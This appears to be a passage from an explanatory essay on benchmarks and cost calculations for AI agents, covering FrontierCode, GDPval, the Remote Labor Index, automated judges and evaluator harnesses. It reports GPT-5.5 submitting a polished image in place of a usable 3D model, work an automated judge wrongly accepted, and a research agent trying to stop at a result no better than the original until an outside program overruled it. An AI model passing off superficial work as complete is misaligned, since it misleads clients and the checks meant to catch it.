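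*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, whose maintainers wrote the grading criteria. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would treat as a reason to reject it. One task asks for a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 kept using the function for the first line of a long warning and printing the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later redirects warnings to a file, the remaining lines will go somewhere else. No ordinary test would catch this, and the maintainer considered it a reason to reject the change.

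In June, Opus 4.8 led with a score of 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. By September, on a revised version of the full set, OpenAI reported 64.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The revision makes the scores hard to compare, but agents seem to be getting better at writing code that people would accept. Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells a coding agent. Tests and models do the grading, so the scores are a substitute for a maintainer's decision.

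### What people would pay for

Two other benchmarks compare agents' work with what professionals delivered for similar jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), covers 44 occupations. *GDPval* (2025) explains that each task is based on work an experienced professional produced, and that other experts compare the agent's work directly with the professional's. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and 3D models. Evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

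GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The same model succeeded on 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Both figures count a tie as a success, so most of the difference probably comes from the work itself. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects totaling more than 6,000 hours of work and more than $140,000 in value, an average of about 25 hours and $583 each. Many of them require professional design software. A model can be very useful for one kind of paid work and nearly useless for another, so a loop should estimate p from similar jobs, not from a general score. Even a perfect score on either benchmark wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

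Success rates on the Remote Labor Index are rising quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's July update, reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5 in the same update. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra came out after it.

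Whether a 15.8% success rate is worth paying for depends on what each attempt costs. If unacceptable work were worth nothing and Fable 5's successes were spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, an average attempt would earn 0.158 × $583 = $92. The researchers let it spend up to $150 per project, so attempts that used the whole budget would lose money on average. But they set the limit high enough for most projects to finish below it, so a typical attempt might still make a profit.

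The client also has to find out which attempts succeeded. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the agent's and the professional's files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers tuned it to match people's overall acceptance rate for four older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so at most about a third of the work it approved was good enough. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

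The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be useful for choosing an agent, but using it to decide whether to send a client the result would be risky.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take professionals longer. Current models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. So on this kind of work, a loop can't use a job's expected length to estimate the agent's chance of success.

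Models also differ in how much work they put into the same kind of task. On GDPval tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 24 turns for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A developer who moves a loop from one model to another should therefore measure c again.

### When the highest score is worth less

A score that averages over many cases can rank two results in the wrong order for the person who will use them. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* gives an example from a computer model that predicts how much land burns in different parts of the world. An agent searching for a better formula had two candidates that were almost tied.

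| Candidate | Global score | Change in the boreal forests' score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The original model predicted too much fire in regions where little burns, so both candidates lowered its predictions. The aggressive one also lowered them in northern forests that do burn. The difference in global score is small enough to be noise, but the loss of accuracy in those forests is too large to be. An average can easily hide such a loss. If nine regions each improve by 0.01 and the tenth gets worse by 0.08, the average of all ten still rises by 0.001.

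For someone planning for fires in Canada or Siberia, the top-scoring candidate is worse than the model they already had. Someone who needs only a worldwide total might not care which they use, so the specification has to name the cases that matter to the user, and the loop should check each separately.

In this study, whenever the agent finished an evaluation, a program outside the agent sent a summary to a judge, which considered where each candidate helped and where it did harm. The judge rejected the top scorer because of the forests, and the gentler candidate was accepted. The judge and the agent were both GPT-5.5, so the judge didn't need to be a stronger model.

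The program also kept the agent from settling for its first defensible answer. Besides reopening the search that then turned up nothing better, it blocked the agent's attempt to stop at a candidate whose score was within noise of the original model's. Adding a prompt paragraph that encouraged the agent to borrow ideas from other fields had not made it search longer.

A search that finds nothing can still have been worth making. But the study does not report how many resources the extra searching used, and its clearest evidence comes from a single run. It shows that an outside program can overrule an agent that stops too soon, but not how often doing so would be worthwhile.

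### When an evaluator repays its cost

Evaluators cost money too. In *Anthropic agent harness design*, yx-yan reports that Anthropic's attempt at a game maker with a single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while its attempt with the full system, including a planner and an evaluator, took six hours and cost $200.

Only the full system's version worked, but the stopping rule also depends on what a working game maker is worth. If it is worth $400, the full system has to raise the chance of getting one by 48 percentage points to justify the extra $191. If it is worth $4,000, 5 points are enough. The same $200 would also pay for 22 attempts by the single agent. If each attempt had a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be about 90%. However, someone would have to test all 22, and the same model might well make the same mistake each time.

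Rajasekaran, the engineer who built the system, concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably by itself. With Claude Opus 4.5, the builds were close to that limit, and the evaluator caught important faults throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 could do more by itself, so the evaluator was unnecessary for some tasks. It was still useful for the music program, which took about four hours and $124 to build.

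An evaluator can stop being worth its cost when the agent's model improves. Suppose an evaluator costs $5 per run and catches 70% of bad results, and each catch saves $200. Suppose it also rejects 10% of good results, which wastes a $6 attempt each time. If 40% of the agent's results are bad, the evaluator gains about $51 per run. If a better model produces bad results only 2% of the time, the same evaluator loses almost $3 per run. It would still be worth running with the better model if each catch saved $10,000. Developers should repeat the calculation whenever they change the model or use the agent for more serious work.

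More rounds of evaluation can also make the work worse. In the website experiments, Rajasekaran often preferred a version from the middle of a run. The designs tended to become more complicated as the agent responded to each critique with a more ambitious design. A loop that relied on the evaluator's scores would not have gone back to the version he preferred.

Whether another round is worth its cost depends partly on what the loop does with earlier versions. Suppose the next round has a 30% chance of making a website worth $50 more, a 30% chance of making it worth $50 less, and otherwise changes nothing. If the loop always delivers the last version, the gains and losses cancel out on average, so the round isn't worth $6. If the loop saves every version and someone picks the best, a worse version can be discarded, so the round is worth $15 on average, minus the cost of the time spent choosing.
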